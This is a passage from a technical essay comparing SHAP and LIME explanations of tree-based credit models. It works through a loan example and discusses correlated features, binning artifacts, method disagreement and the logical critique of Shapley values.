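Baseline SHAP uses one reference case, while background SHAP repeats the calculation for many reference cases, called the background data, and averages the scores. If the background data consisted of the reference applicant and Q, P's duration would get 0.40 against one and 0.60 against the other, for an average of 0.50. Savings would average 0.10 and age 0.02. The base value would be 0.20, the average of the two reference predictions, and the scores would again add up to the difference between P's prediction of 0.82 and the base value.

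Path-dependent SHAP uses the number of training cases that reached each node instead of reference cases. Tree software usually stores these counts with the model. At each test, the calculation follows the applicant's branch if the tested feature is present. If the feature is missing, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by the share of training cases that went each way. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) writes the outcome as a sum over leaves, multiplying each leaf's output by one factor for every feature on its path. This is again a sum over rules, but some of the factors are fractions instead of ones or zeros.

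The two treatments can give different answers when features are correlated. Suppose that 60% of all applicants have savings under 100, but 80% of those with long loans do. To predict for P with savings missing, background SHAP draws savings from everyone:

0.6 × 0.82 + 0.4 × 0.42 = 0.66

The loan tree tests savings only after it has set aside the short loans, so the stored counts reflect the 80%, and path-dependent SHAP gets

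0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.42 = 0.74

Researchers disagree about whether SHAP should account for correlations between features. Background SHAP deliberately ignores them to show how the model responds when features change separately, even if that produces unlikely applicants. The alternative is to average over people who resemble the applicant on the features that are present. This better reflects the data but can give a score to a feature the model never uses. Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022), in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*, report the concern that ignoring correlations can hide a model's indirect dependence on a sensitive feature.

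Path-dependent SHAP falls between the two. Its designers meant it to follow the data, but it captures a correlation only when the tree happens to test the features in a helpful order. If P's savings are present and duration is missing, the calculation at the root uses the overall share of long loans, even though people with low savings take out long loans more often. Zhou and colleagues propose fitting a small model at each split that uses the present features to predict which branch a case would take. This addresses the problem but requires many extra models.

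### TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP

Applying the Shapley formula directly is impractical for most models, because 30 features have more than a billion combinations. TreeSHAP avoids listing them. Its path-dependent version moves down each tree and tracks what proportion of the combinations of each size would reach each node. For T trees with up to L leaves and a depth of D, the computation grows in proportion to T × L × D², instead of doubling with every added feature. Lundberg, Erion and Lee used it to explain a prediction from a model with 100 features and 1,000 trees of depth 10 in 0.08 seconds.

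The original background version of TreeSHAP is slower because it goes through the trees again for each reference case. According to Nadel and Wettenstein, the standard SHAP software uses at most 100 background rows and ignores the rest without warning. WOODELF avoids these repeated passes through the trees by grouping reference cases that meet the same conditions of a rule, since they all lead to the same shares. Switching to path-dependent SHAP only requires replacing the groups' observed frequencies with estimates from the training counts.

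The time savings are largest on big datasets. For about 3 million network connections and 5 million background cases, Nadel and Wettenstein estimate that the original algorithm would take eight years. The best earlier method took 44 minutes, and WOODELF took 162 seconds on an ordinary processor. Its path-dependent version took 96 seconds. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) says path-dependent SHAP is the most widely used variant because it is efficient, but its speed advantage now looks small.

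KernelSHAP works for any model because it only needs to query the model's outputs. It finds the scores by regression, choosing them to minimise

Σ_S w(S) × [ v(S) − v(none) − Σ φᵢ ]²

where the inner sum covers the features in S and the weight is

w(S) = (M − 1) ÷ [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

The weight is infinite when S is empty or contains every feature, so the scores must match the outputs for those two cases exactly. For P, the other six combinations have equal weights, and the regression again returns 0.40, 0.20 and 0.04. LIME also fits a weighted linear model, but with different weights.

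With more features, KernelSHAP has to sample combinations, so its scores vary from run to run. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling methods would need almost two days of processor time to get precise scores for their kidney disease data, which have 333 features. TreeSHAP has no sampling error, so KernelSHAP makes little sense for a tree ensemble unless the trees are unavailable.

### Two trees that compute the same function

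Path-dependent scores can change even when the model's predictions do not. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025) prove this with two small trees in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*. Tree A tests feature x₁ first and tree B tests feature x₂ first, but they give the same prediction for every input: 10 when x₁ and x₂ are both low or both high, and −5 when one is low and the other is high.

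The features are correlated. Of 2,500 training cases, 500 are low on both, 1,500 are high on both, and 250 fall into each of the mixed groups. For a case that is low on both features, the calculations go as follows:

| | Tree A, path-dependent | Tree B, path-dependent | Either tree, background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with both missing | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Output with only x₁ present | 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
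| Output with only x₂ present | −0.5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| Output with both present | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Score for x₁ | 4.25 | −1.25 | 1.5 |
| Score for x₂ | −1.25 | 4.25 | 1.5 |

The difference comes from the cases that each method averages over. When only x₁ is present, the calculation for tree A follows the branch where x₁ is low. There, 500 of the 750 training cases are also low on x₂, so the average output is 5. Tree B tests x₂ at the root, where only 750 of all 2,500 cases are low on x₂, so the average is −0.5. As a result, x₁ scores 4.25 in tree A and −1.25 in tree B, so it appears to raise the prediction in one tree and lower it in the other. These scores stay the same however large the training sample becomes.

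Training would produce only one of the two trees, but which one can be close to arbitrary. In *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) built a pair of equivalent trees whose first splits fit the data almost equally well, so a training algorithm could easily have chosen either. The top-ranked feature under path-dependent SHAP differed between the two trees for at least 27% of cases. This could have legal consequences in lending, since US lenders have to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision.

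How often the problem matters in practice is less clear. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues trained boosted trees on 96 public datasets and estimated the importance of separate main effects and interactions. In 33 datasets, at least one leading estimate based on stored training counts differed by more than 30% from the estimate based on the full background data. With 100 random background cases, that happened in only nine datasets. The study measured separate effects rather than SHAP values, which combine several effects, but its results suggest that even a small background sample is usually better than the stored counts.

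Scores can also be fragile when few training cases support a leaf. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) measures this by adding a few imaginary cases to the leaves and reporting the resulting range for each SHAP value. When the range is wide, the exact value should not be given much weight.

### From single predictions to the whole model

The usual global summary is the mean absolute SHAP value of each feature. Users can also average the signed values, either over all cases or within bins, which are ranges of one feature's values.

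For example, suppose that a bank has eight equally large groups of applicants, one for each combination of long or short loans, low or high savings, and younger or older age. If these applicants also serve as the background data, the base value is 0.40 and the averages are:

| Feature | Mean absolute value | Mean signed value | Signed mean by bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.20 | 0 | over 24 months: +0.20; 24 or less: −0.20 |
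| Savings | 0.10 | 0 | under 100: +0.10; 100 or more: −0.10 |
| Age | 0.02 | 0 | under 25: +0.02; 25 or over: −0.02 |

The mean absolute SHAP value ranks the features but doesn't show direction. The signed mean doesn't help here because the positive and negative scores cancel. Averaging within bins keeps size and direction but hides some variation. For example, the score for a long loan is 0.25 for applicants with low savings and 0.15 for the rest.

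Zhou and colleagues call this kind of averaging ad hoc and warn that the result depends on the method. One alternative is to apply the Shapley formula to the variance of the predictions, so that each feature's score is the part of the variance it accounts for. In the example, duration would get about 75%, savings 25% and age less than 1%. By mean absolute value, the shares are 63%, 31% and 6%. The order is the same, but an auditor who ignores features below 5% would drop age only under the variance method.

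### Thresholds and combinations

P's duration score would be 0.40 whether the loan was for 25 months or 60, because both are over the threshold. Filom and colleagues prove a general version of this. Extending every threshold in a tree across the whole range of inputs forms a grid, and both background and path-dependent scores are constant within each cell. The loan tree's three thresholds form a grid of eight cells. R5 and R6 each cover two cells, because the grid also divides short loans by savings. Two applicants who satisfy the same rule can therefore get different scores, including a score for a feature that the rule does not mention.

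Because scores change only at thresholds, a plot of many applicants' duration scores against their durations would show a jump at 24 months. With thousands of trees, there are more jumps and they are smaller, so the plot looks more like a curve. A reader can therefore partly recover the thresholds from many scores, but not from a single score.

Scores also don't show which conditions have to hold together. If P had a short loan, the loan tree would predict a risk of 0.22, because a short loan also removes the effect of savings. Subtracting P's duration score from the prediction gives 0.42 instead. That would be correct for a model that simply added 0.40 for a long loan, 0.20 for low savings and 0.04 for youth to a base of 0.18. Both models give P exactly the same scores, so a reader can't work out from the scores alone how much a shorter loan would lower the risk.

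SHAP interaction values restore part of this information. For features i and j, the calculation compares the effect of adding both with the sum of their separate effects:

v(S, i and j) − v(S and i) − v(S and j) + v(S)

It then averages the result over the possible sets S of other features. For P's duration and savings, with age missing, this is 0.78 − 0.38 − 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.40, and it is also 0.40 with age present. In the version by Lundberg, Erion and Lee, each feature gets half of the interaction, and the rest of its SHAP value is its main effect:

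| | Duration | Savings | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Savings | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Age | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The main effects are on the diagonal, and each row adds up to the feature's ordinary SHAP value. The table shows that low savings have no effect on their own and that P's savings score comes entirely from the combination with a long loan. It also rules out the model that adds separate amounts, which would have zeros everywhere off the diagonal. Nadel and Wettenstein define the interaction without halving it, so their method would report 0.40 for the same pair. Comparing results from different software therefore requires knowing which definition each program uses.

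In Lundberg and colleagues' mortality model, people with a systolic blood pressure of 180 got quite different scores for it. Interaction values showed that much of the difference came from age, since high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more in younger people. They also showed that the gap in risk between men and women was widest at around age 60. This pattern was hard to see in the ordinary scores because being male raised the predicted risk at every age.

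Interaction values still depend on how one treats missing features. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues examined a model of income based on US census data. When they estimated interactions using background data, being of prime working age had a small positive interaction with being a husband, and an interaction near zero or slightly negative with being a wife. The estimate based on training counts was zero for both, which would suggest that age affected the predicted incomes of husbands and wives in the same way.

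Pairwise interaction values also can't fully describe every rule. If three conditions have an effect only when all of them hold, the pairwise values spread that effect over three pairs. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* and *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) describe algorithms that can compute interactions among larger groups of features. But the results soon become hard to read. The mortality model's 79 features form 3,081 pairs and 79,079 groups of three, and none of their interaction values includes a threshold.

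## How LIME scores a tree model

LIME's usual output for tabular data includes ranges of values, which SHAP's scores do not. A line of it might read "duration over 18 months: +0.20". LIME takes the 18 from the spread of loan durations in the data, without using the model's internal structure, so the tree may have no split there even though the line resembles a condition from a rule.

### The default procedure

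The documentation of the LIME software gives the default settings, and Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out the algorithm for numerical features. To explain one case, LIME does the following:

1. It cuts each feature into bins that hold equal shares of the training data. The default is four bins, and R Documentation's *lime* lists the same default for the R version.
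2. It generates 5,000 altered cases. For each feature it picks a bin at random, with equal chances, and draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges.
3. It gets the model's prediction for every altered case.
4. It replaces each feature of an altered case with a 1 if the value lies in the same bin as the original case's value, and a 0 if it does not.
5. It gives more weight to altered cases that share more bins with the original.
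6. It fits a linear model that predicts the outputs from the ones and zeros. The coefficients of this model are the feature scores.

In symbols, LIME chooses the coefficients β to minimise

Σᵢ wᵢ × [ f(xᵢ) − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼ zᵢⱼ ]²

where f(xᵢ) is the model's output for altered case i, zᵢⱼ is its 1 or 0 for feature j, and β₀ is the intercept. It also adds a small penalty on large coefficients, which hardly matters with 5,000 cases. The weight is

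wᵢ = exp(−k ÷ 2ν²)

where k is the number of features on which the altered case is in a different bin, and ν is a setting called the bandwidth. A larger bandwidth makes the weights more equal.

The default bandwidth is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. With three features, an altered case has a weight of 0.74 if one bin differs, 0.55 if two do and 0.41 if all three do, so an applicant who shares none of P's bins still counts 41% as much as one who shares all of them. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) warns that binning before sampling produces something closer to a global sample than a local one and relies on the weights to correct this, which the default weights do only mildly.

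### What a coefficient measures

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of altered cases grows, and they give a formula for those values. With a very large bandwidth it reduces to

βⱼ = average output in the case's own bin of feature j − average output in the other bins

Both averages run over all the altered cases in those bins, whatever values their other features have.

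The coefficients are also linear in the model, so a forest's LIME scores are the averages of its trees' scores. A tree's scores are in turn the sum of what its rules contribute. Geometrically, a rule is a rectangle, because it sets a range for each feature it tests. Garreau and von Luxburg work out the scores for a function that equals 1 inside one rectangle and 0 outside, assuming that the rectangle fits within a single bin of every feature. Larger rules can be cut into pieces that fit. The result depends on five quantities:

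- p, the number of bins per feature
- d, the number of features
- m, the number of features on which the case and the rectangle are in different bins
- s, the share of the samples in the rectangle's bins that land inside the rectangle
- w, the weight of an altered case that differs from the original in one bin

With D = (1 + (p − 1) × w)ᵈ⁻¹, the rectangle contributes

- s × wᵐ ÷ D to each feature on which the case shares the rectangle's bin
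- −s × wᵐ⁻¹ ÷ [ (p − 1) × D ] to each feature on which it does not

and multiplying by the rule's output gives the rule's share of the scores.

The first expression is positive even when the case is far from the rectangle on every other feature, so a rule can raise a feature's score for a case that is far from satisfying the rule. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this by training a regression tree on a function of two features that is flat except for one bump. LIME correctly gave high scores for a case near the bump. But it also gave the first feature a high score for two cases far from the bump, where the output hardly changed, because their values for that feature fell in the same bin as the bump. Garreau and von Luxburg call such scores artifacts and expect them to be less visible with many features, since cases and rectangles then line up less often.

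### Bins that match the tree

Suppose LIME uses two bins per feature for the loan tree, with edges exactly at the tree's thresholds of 24 months, 100 Marks and age 25. The bins form eight boxes, which all count equally if the bandwidth is very large. P's scores are then:

| Feature | Average output in P's bin | Average output in the other bin | P's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
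| Savings | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Age | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

These scores equal P's SHAP values against the reference applicant because the loan tree's only interaction is between two features, and both methods split it equally. The methods can differ on other trees. For example, if a model's output were 1 when three conditions all held and 0 otherwise, SHAP would give each feature 1/3 and LIME would give each 1/4.

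P's LIME scores don't add up to the loan tree's prediction, even with perfect bins. The intercept is 0.08 and the scores sum to 0.64, so the linear model predicts 0.72 for P, while the tree predicts 0.82. The predictions differ because a linear model can't reproduce the interaction between duration and savings.

LIME gives Q −0.40 for duration, 0.20 for savings and 0.04 for age. The negative duration score makes sense because a short loan lowers the risk. The savings score is an artifact of the kind that Garreau and von Luxburg describe. Savings make no difference to a 20-month loan, but Q shares the low-savings bin with R1 and R2, which have the highest outputs in the tree. The default bandwidth reduces the score only to 0.17. SHAP can have the same problem to a lesser degree. With the eight equal groups of applicants as background data, it gives Q's savings 0.05.

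Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME correctly gives a score of zero, apart from sampling noise, to a feature the model never uses. Loan size would therefore score roughly zero, even if large loans were nearly always long ones, because LIME's sampling, like background SHAP, ignores correlations between features.

### An edge in the wrong place

LIME normally has no access to the tree's thresholds. If half of the bank's applicants want loans of 18 months or less, splitting loan duration into two bins with equal numbers of applicants puts the boundary at 18 months. P's 36-month loan and Q's 20-month loan then both fall in the upper bin.

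Suppose half of the samples in that bin are over 24 months, and the other two edges still match the tree. The average output in the upper bin is halfway between 0.60 and 0.20, which is 0.40. In the lower bin it is 0.20, so duration scores the difference, which is also 0.20. Savings matter only for long loans, which now make up a quarter of the samples instead of half, so the savings score drops to 0.10. Age stays at 0.04.

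| Applicant | Duration | Savings | Age | Linear model's prediction | Loan tree's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Q | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.22 |

The explanation for Q now includes "duration over 18 months: +0.20", which wrongly suggests that the length of the loan raised Q's risk. The tree puts Q in its low-risk branch, and SHAP against the reference applicant gives Q's duration a score of zero. Anyone who mistook 18 months for a threshold in the model would advise Q to ask for a shorter loan, which would change nothing. They would also tell P to cut the loan to 18 months when 24 would be enough.

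P and Q get identical scores because LIME uses only the bins a case falls in, not its exact values. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that all cases in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. The tree model's output can vary among those cases, but LIME's linear model makes the same prediction for all of them, so the scores can't match every case's output.

Conversely, two loans on either side of a bin edge can get opposite duration scores even though the tree treats them alike. With the edge at 18 months, a loan of 18 months gets −0.20 and a loan of 19 months gets +0.20. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, note more generally that combining bins with a linear model loses the precise location of the explained model's decision boundary.

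### How the bandwidth can reverse a score

Changing the bandwidth can even change a coefficient's sign. Garreau and von Luxburg observed this in a model of wine quality that was not a tree, but it can happen with a tree too. For example, a tree might predict 0.10 more risk for applicants under 25 than for older ones on long loans, and 0.30 less on short loans. When LIME explains the prediction for a young applicant who wants a long loan, a very large bandwidth gives both loan types equal weight, so the score for being under 25 is 0.5 × 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.30 = −0.10. A narrower bandwidth might put 90% of the weight on long loans, which would make the score 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.30 = +0.06.

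The narrower bandwidth gives the better answer here, since youth does raise this applicant's predicted risk. But if the bandwidth is too small, nearly all the weights vanish and the penalty in the fit pushes every coefficient towards zero. LIME then also needs many more samples to give stable results. Garreau and von Luxburg therefore recommend a large bandwidth and consider the default satisfactory. A large bandwidth seems right for stability, but it makes the scores less local for a tree with strong interactions.

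### Better bins and repeated runs

Finer bins reduce the error from a misplaced edge. With duration edges at 12, 18 and 30 months, P is in the top bin and Q is in the bin below it. If half of the samples in Q's bin are over 24 months, P's duration score becomes 0.33 and Q's falls to 0.07, which is still positive but much closer to zero.

But adding bins can hide a feature's importance. Suppose a model's average output rises steadily across five duration bins, from 0.2 to 0.6. The average is 0.4 in the middle bin and 0.4 across the other four, so LIME gives an applicant in the middle bin a score of zero for duration, even though duration matters a great deal. Garreau and von Luxburg produced this effect with a linear model when going from four bins to five brought all ten LIME coefficients close to zero for the same case.

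A more direct remedy is to take the bin edges from the tree's own splits, which the LIME software allows through a custom binning function. For the loan tree, this would restore Q's duration score of −0.40, but the artifact for savings would remain. The remedy is harder to apply to an ensemble, which may split one feature at hundreds of thresholds. With 100 bins, only about 50 of the 5,000 altered cases would share the original case's bin, so someone would have to choose the thresholds that matter most.

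Another option is to fit a small tree and use its splits as the bin edges. *Using LIME to Interpret a Random Forest Model* describes a test of this on a forest of 300 trees that predicts whether two bullets came from the same gun. With the R package's own sampling methods, LIME listed features as evidence for a match when the forest had predicted a non-match. Bins from small trees, fitted either to the forest's output or to the true answers, typically brought LIME's linear model closest to the forest's predictions. But the fit was always poor, and the top feature depended on the method used. The researchers suspected that a linear model was too simple for the forest and suggested using a tree instead.

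Sokol and Flach also recommend replacing the linear model with a decision tree, which would choose the bins and supply the explanation. *bLIMEy* (2019) points out that such a tree can give logical conditions, while a linear model gives only feature importance. This solves the bin-edge problem by turning LIME into a local rule method. It is one of many modifications to LIME, and *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists 18 variants for general tabular data alone.

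Repeating LIME with different random samples shows how much of a score is noise. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, did this for 120 people whose incomes a random forest had classified as above or below $50,000. Relative to the total size of the scores, LIME's score for age varied about five times as much between runs as KernelSHAP's. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for KernelSHAP, although for each method the top three features were usually the same in both runs. Patel switched off LIME's binning for these runs and gave the two methods different amounts of computation, so the factor of five may not apply to the default settings.

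Repeated runs can't reveal a misplaced edge, because each run would give Q's duration roughly the same 0.20. The quality of the linear fit is a better check. LIME reports the linear model's prediction for the case and the model's R², which is the share of the variation in the altered cases' outputs that the model explains. For the loan tree with a very large bandwidth, R² is 0.83 with matching edges and 0.32 with the duration edge at 18. The linear model's prediction for Q is an even clearer warning, at 0.47 against the tree's 0.22. In Patel's tests, the median R² was 0.545 without binning and about 0.62 with LIME's default bins, so a mediocre fit may be common in practice.

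## Why rules and scores agree or conflict

SHAP and LIME rank the features behind Q's prediction in the same order by absolute value, but they disagree about whether the 20-month loan lowered or raised Q's predicted risk. With the eight equal groups of applicants as background data, Q's SHAP values are −0.25 for duration, +0.05 for savings and +0.02 for age. LIME, with its duration edge at 18 months, gives +0.20, +0.10 and +0.04.

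### Measuring agreement

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use methods like SHAP and LIME at work. Twenty-one had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. They judged disagreement mainly by which features ranked highest, in what order and with what signs. All but one thought score sizes were not comparable between methods.

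The researchers turned these answers into six measures. The last column applies them to Q's two explanations, using all three features:

| Measure | Definition | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top k features that both explanations include | 1 |
| Rank agreement | share that both put in the same position | 1 |
| Sign agreement | share that both include with the same sign | 2/3 |
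| Signed rank agreement | share with the same position and sign | 2/3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation of the two rankings | 1 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of feature pairs in the same order | 1 |

Feature agreement must be 1 here because the model has only three features and all of them are in the top three. The measure is informative only when k, the number of top features compared, is much smaller than the total. Krishna and colleagues found more disagreement on German Credit, which has 20 features, than on a seven-feature dataset of criminal defendants, possibly because 20 features can be ranked in many more ways.

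Some differences are only sampling noise. Patel called a change in a score "large" only if it was larger than 95% of the differences between repeated runs of the same method.

All of these measures need a score for each feature, which a rule set doesn't provide. Counting the rules that use a feature gives a size but no sign. A better conversion takes the coverage-weighted average output of the rules that apply within a bin and subtracts the overall average. With the eight equal groups, the loan tree's average output is 0.60 for long loans and 0.40 overall, so "over 24 months" gets +0.20. "Savings under 100" gets +0.10 and "under 25" gets +0.02.

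These equal the mean SHAP values for the same bins. The match holds for any model if the features are independent and the explained cases also serve as the background data, because interaction effects then cancel within each bin. Under those conditions, a faithful rule set weighted this way must agree with binned SHAP values. In practice, people rarely make this conversion. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues compare rule counts with average scores bin by bin, but they judge agreement by eye.

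### An audit of a credit model

The credit-risk study *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, August 2026) shows how much the choice of measure matters. Pratama and Tseng trained a model on 32,581 loan applications. The model combines four boosted-tree models with a neural network, so it is not purely a tree ensemble. They ranked its 17 input columns by SHAP, using 100 applicants, and by LIME, using 50.

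The two top-ten lists shared eight features, about two more than the average for two random lists of ten out of 17. Random lists would share eight or more about 5% of the time. The order of the eight shared features matched only loosely. Of their 28 pairs, 20 were in the same order, giving a Kendall's rank correlation of 0.43. A correlation at least that far from zero would arise by chance 18% of the time. The top-three lists shared one feature. LIME's first feature, whether the applicant owns a home, was eleventh under SHAP.

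SHAP rankings of the five component models agreed better with one another, with an average correlation of 0.78. Switching between SHAP and LIME therefore changed the feature ranking more than switching between quite different models did. Some of the gap may come from the different samples of applicants.

The system averaged the two sets of scores and passed the top four features to a small language model, which wrote a reason for each decision. Pratama and Tseng had expected averaging to make the explanation more robust. They concluded that averaging two rankings with different orders produces a third that represents no consensus, and that combining only the sets of features would be safer.

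### Counts and effects

Age ties with duration for first place in the loan tree when features are ranked by the number of rules that test them, but it ranks last by mean absolute SHAP value, at 0.02. Both rankings are correct, because every rule tests age but the test hardly changes the output.

Splits deep in a tree can cause the same conflict, because they add to the count even if they affect very few cases. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues attribute some mismatches in their weather data to this.

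The scores are more useful to a bank that wants to know what drives its predictions, but the rules are better for checking whether it uses age at all, because a small average can hide a large effect on a few people. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) notes that practitioners often drop features with small averages, and counts a feature as safe to drop only if it doesn't influence the model's output on the data. Age does influence the loan tree's output, so it isn't safe to drop even though its score is only 0.02.

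### Averages that cancel

Suppose a model has two independent yes-or-no features, each "on" in half of all cases. It outputs 1 when exactly one is on and 0 otherwise, much like Deng's game with players 1 and 2. A tree needs four rules to represent this model, and every rule names both features.

The average output is 0.5. When only the first feature is on, the output is 1 and each feature gets a SHAP value of +0.25. When both are on, the output is 0 and each gets −0.25. The bin "first feature on" contains equal numbers of these cases, so the mean signed SHAP value is zero there, as it is in every other bin. A heat map of these means would be blank, even though the model's output depends entirely on the two features.

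The mean absolute SHAP value of 0.25 shows that the features matter, and SHAP interaction values show that they matter only in combination. LIME can miss the pattern even for a single case. With matching bins and a very large bandwidth, its coefficients for both features are zero, because the average output is 0.5 whether a feature is on or off. At the default bandwidth, the coefficients are about 0.22 for a case with an output of 1.

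A milder version appears in the credit audit. Income raised the predicted risk for some applicants and lowered it for others, and the more common direction applied to only 53% of applicants. A signed average could therefore make income look unimportant, although it ranked third by mean absolute value. Pratama and Tseng attribute some of the variation in direction to an interaction between income and loan size.

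### A different reference

Q's rule, R5, doesn't mention savings, yet SHAP gives them +0.05 when the background data are the eight equal groups.

This happens because half of those reference cases have long loans. When Q's duration is missing, the calculation averages over long and short loans, and low savings raise the average output from 0.40 to 0.50. When duration is present, savings add nothing. Savings come before duration in half of the orders, so their score is half of 0.10, or 0.05.

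Q's savings score zero against the reference applicant, who also wants a short loan. The score for duration varies even more with the reference, from zero against the reference applicant to −0.25 against the eight groups and −0.60 against P. The rule stays the same whichever reference is used, because it describes what happens to Q without comparing Q with anyone else.

### Correlated features

Suppose a model has two rules, which predict 0.60 for loans over 24 months and 0.20 for the rest. Half of the bank's loans are long, and every long loan is also a large one. For an applicant who wants a long, large loan, the explanations are:

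| Explanation | Duration | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | in both rules | in neither |
| SHAP that ignores the correlation | +0.20 | 0 |
| SHAP that follows the correlation | +0.10 | +0.10 |

In the last row, knowing the amount is as good as knowing the duration, so the two features share the credit. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions of SHAP agree only when all features are independent.

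In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Bloebaum (2020) argue for the version of SHAP that ignores correlations. They distinguish between observing a feature's value, which also tells us something about the other features, and setting it, which does not. In their view, dropping a feature from a model calls for setting values. This contradicted the developers of the SHAP software, who had treated that version as an approximation to the one that follows correlations. Janzing and colleagues' choice makes more sense for comparison with rules, because it can credit a feature that no rule mentions only if the rules are incomplete.

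Rules can also omit a feature that the model uses. If half the trees in a forest split on duration and the other half on amount, a version of SHAP that ignores the correlation between the two features gives each +0.10. A method that removes redundant rules may keep only the rules about duration, because they reproduce every prediction in the bank's records.

The credit audit has a real example of importance shifting between related features. Interest rate and a previous default had some of the largest coefficients in a logistic regression. In the combined model, they ranked 12th and 16th of 17 under SHAP, apparently because the bank's own loan grade already reflects both. Pratama and Tseng warn that a rejection letter based on these scores would not mention a previous default. Such a letter could mislead the applicant about the decision even if it described the model accurately.

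### Rules that misdescribe the model

Rules and scores sometimes conflict because they explain different outputs. The short rejection rule for the loan tree doesn't include age, yet P's age has a SHAP value of 0.04. The rule explains the decision to reject, while the SHAP value explains the predicted chance of default. If SHAP explains the decision instead, with 1 for rejection and 0 for acceptance, P's duration and savings get 0.5 each against the reference applicant and age gets zero, which agrees with the rule.

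Other conflicts occur because the rule set is wrong, for example when it uses the loan's amount instead of its duration. Background SHAP for the loan tree would reveal this error by giving the amount a score of zero.

Rules with a good overall fidelity score can still contradict the model in particular cases. OptExplain's six rules for diabetes contradicted the forest for eight of 100 patients, and comparing the rules with SHAP values for the forest's prediction is of little use for those eight.

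The scores may also be wrong, as when LIME puts a bin edge in the wrong place or path-dependent SHAP reverses a sign because of the order of the tree's splits.

### The logical critique of SHAP

Since 2023, Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their co-authors have argued that even exact SHAP values can be misleading, because they can be nonzero for features that are irrelevant to a prediction and zero for features that are relevant.

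An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take, and from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. Under this rule-based definition, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) points out that irrelevant features never appear in the rules when all the abductive explanations are written as rules.

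Both alleged faults appear in the loan tree's feature scores. Q's duration and age guarantee the prediction of 0.22, so savings are irrelevant. With the eight groups as background data, savings still score 0.05, more than the 0.02 for age. With the reference applicant as background, savings score zero, but so does duration, which is relevant.

A cleaner example comes from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. Their regression tree has two yes-or-no features and three rules:

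- If x₁ = 1, the output is 1.
- If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the output is 1.5.
- If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, the output is −0.5.

When both features are 1, the first rule gives the output, so x₁ = 1 alone guarantees it. If all four combinations of feature values are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. Fixing x₁ at 1 first raises the average to 1. Fixing x₂ at 1 first raises it to 1.25, and then fixing x₁ at 1 lowers it to 1. The two effects of x₁, +0.25 and −0.25, average to zero, so its SHAP value is zero, while x₂ gets 0.25.

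Scores can rank features misleadingly even without the careful balance of outputs that a score of exactly zero requires. General formulas in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) imply that x₂ would still outrank x₁ if the first rule's output were any value between 0.5 and 1.5. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the problem to yes-or-no functions with arbitrarily many features, and Létoffé and colleagues describe continuous models that have it.

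### Replies to the critique

One reply is that SHAP and relevance measure different things. SHAP divides up the difference between a prediction and an average, and x₂ does raise the average output when x₁ is unknown. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* responds that only x₁ matters in any test of what would keep or change the prediction. Fixing x₁ is enough to keep the prediction the same, and the smallest input change that alters it is to x₁.

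This response is convincing for somebody who wants a different outcome, or who reads a high score as proof that a feature was needed, but it doesn't show that SHAP miscalculates what it is meant to calculate. SHAP's guarantee of a zero score is weaker than the critics' standard, since it covers only features that make no difference in any of the combinations SHAP considers, including those that replace the applicant's other values.

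Another objection is that the examples usually assume all inputs are equally likely. Other background data would change the scores, but Q's case shows that this may only replace one fault with the other. More important, we can't learn from small constructed models how often trained ensembles have the problem. Létoffé and colleagues want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP, and they don't accept its popularity or record of published discoveries as a defence. They are right that popularity doesn't show that the scores are reliable, but such a reassessment needs evidence of how often the problem occurs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a broader survey, makes the narrower claim that Shapley scores can mislead "under certain model structures".

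A tree's own rules can fail the relevance test too. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example of a tree with four yes-or-no features. If x₁ = 1, the output equals x₃. If x₁ = 0, the output is 1 when x₂ = 1 and otherwise equals x₄. The case x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 1 follows a path that tests x₁, x₂ and x₄. But the values of x₁ and x₄ alone guarantee the output of 1, and so do those of x₃ and x₄. The path therefore includes the irrelevant x₂ and leaves out the relevant x₃. Counting path rules leads to the same two mistakes that the critics find in SHAP.

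### Corrected scores

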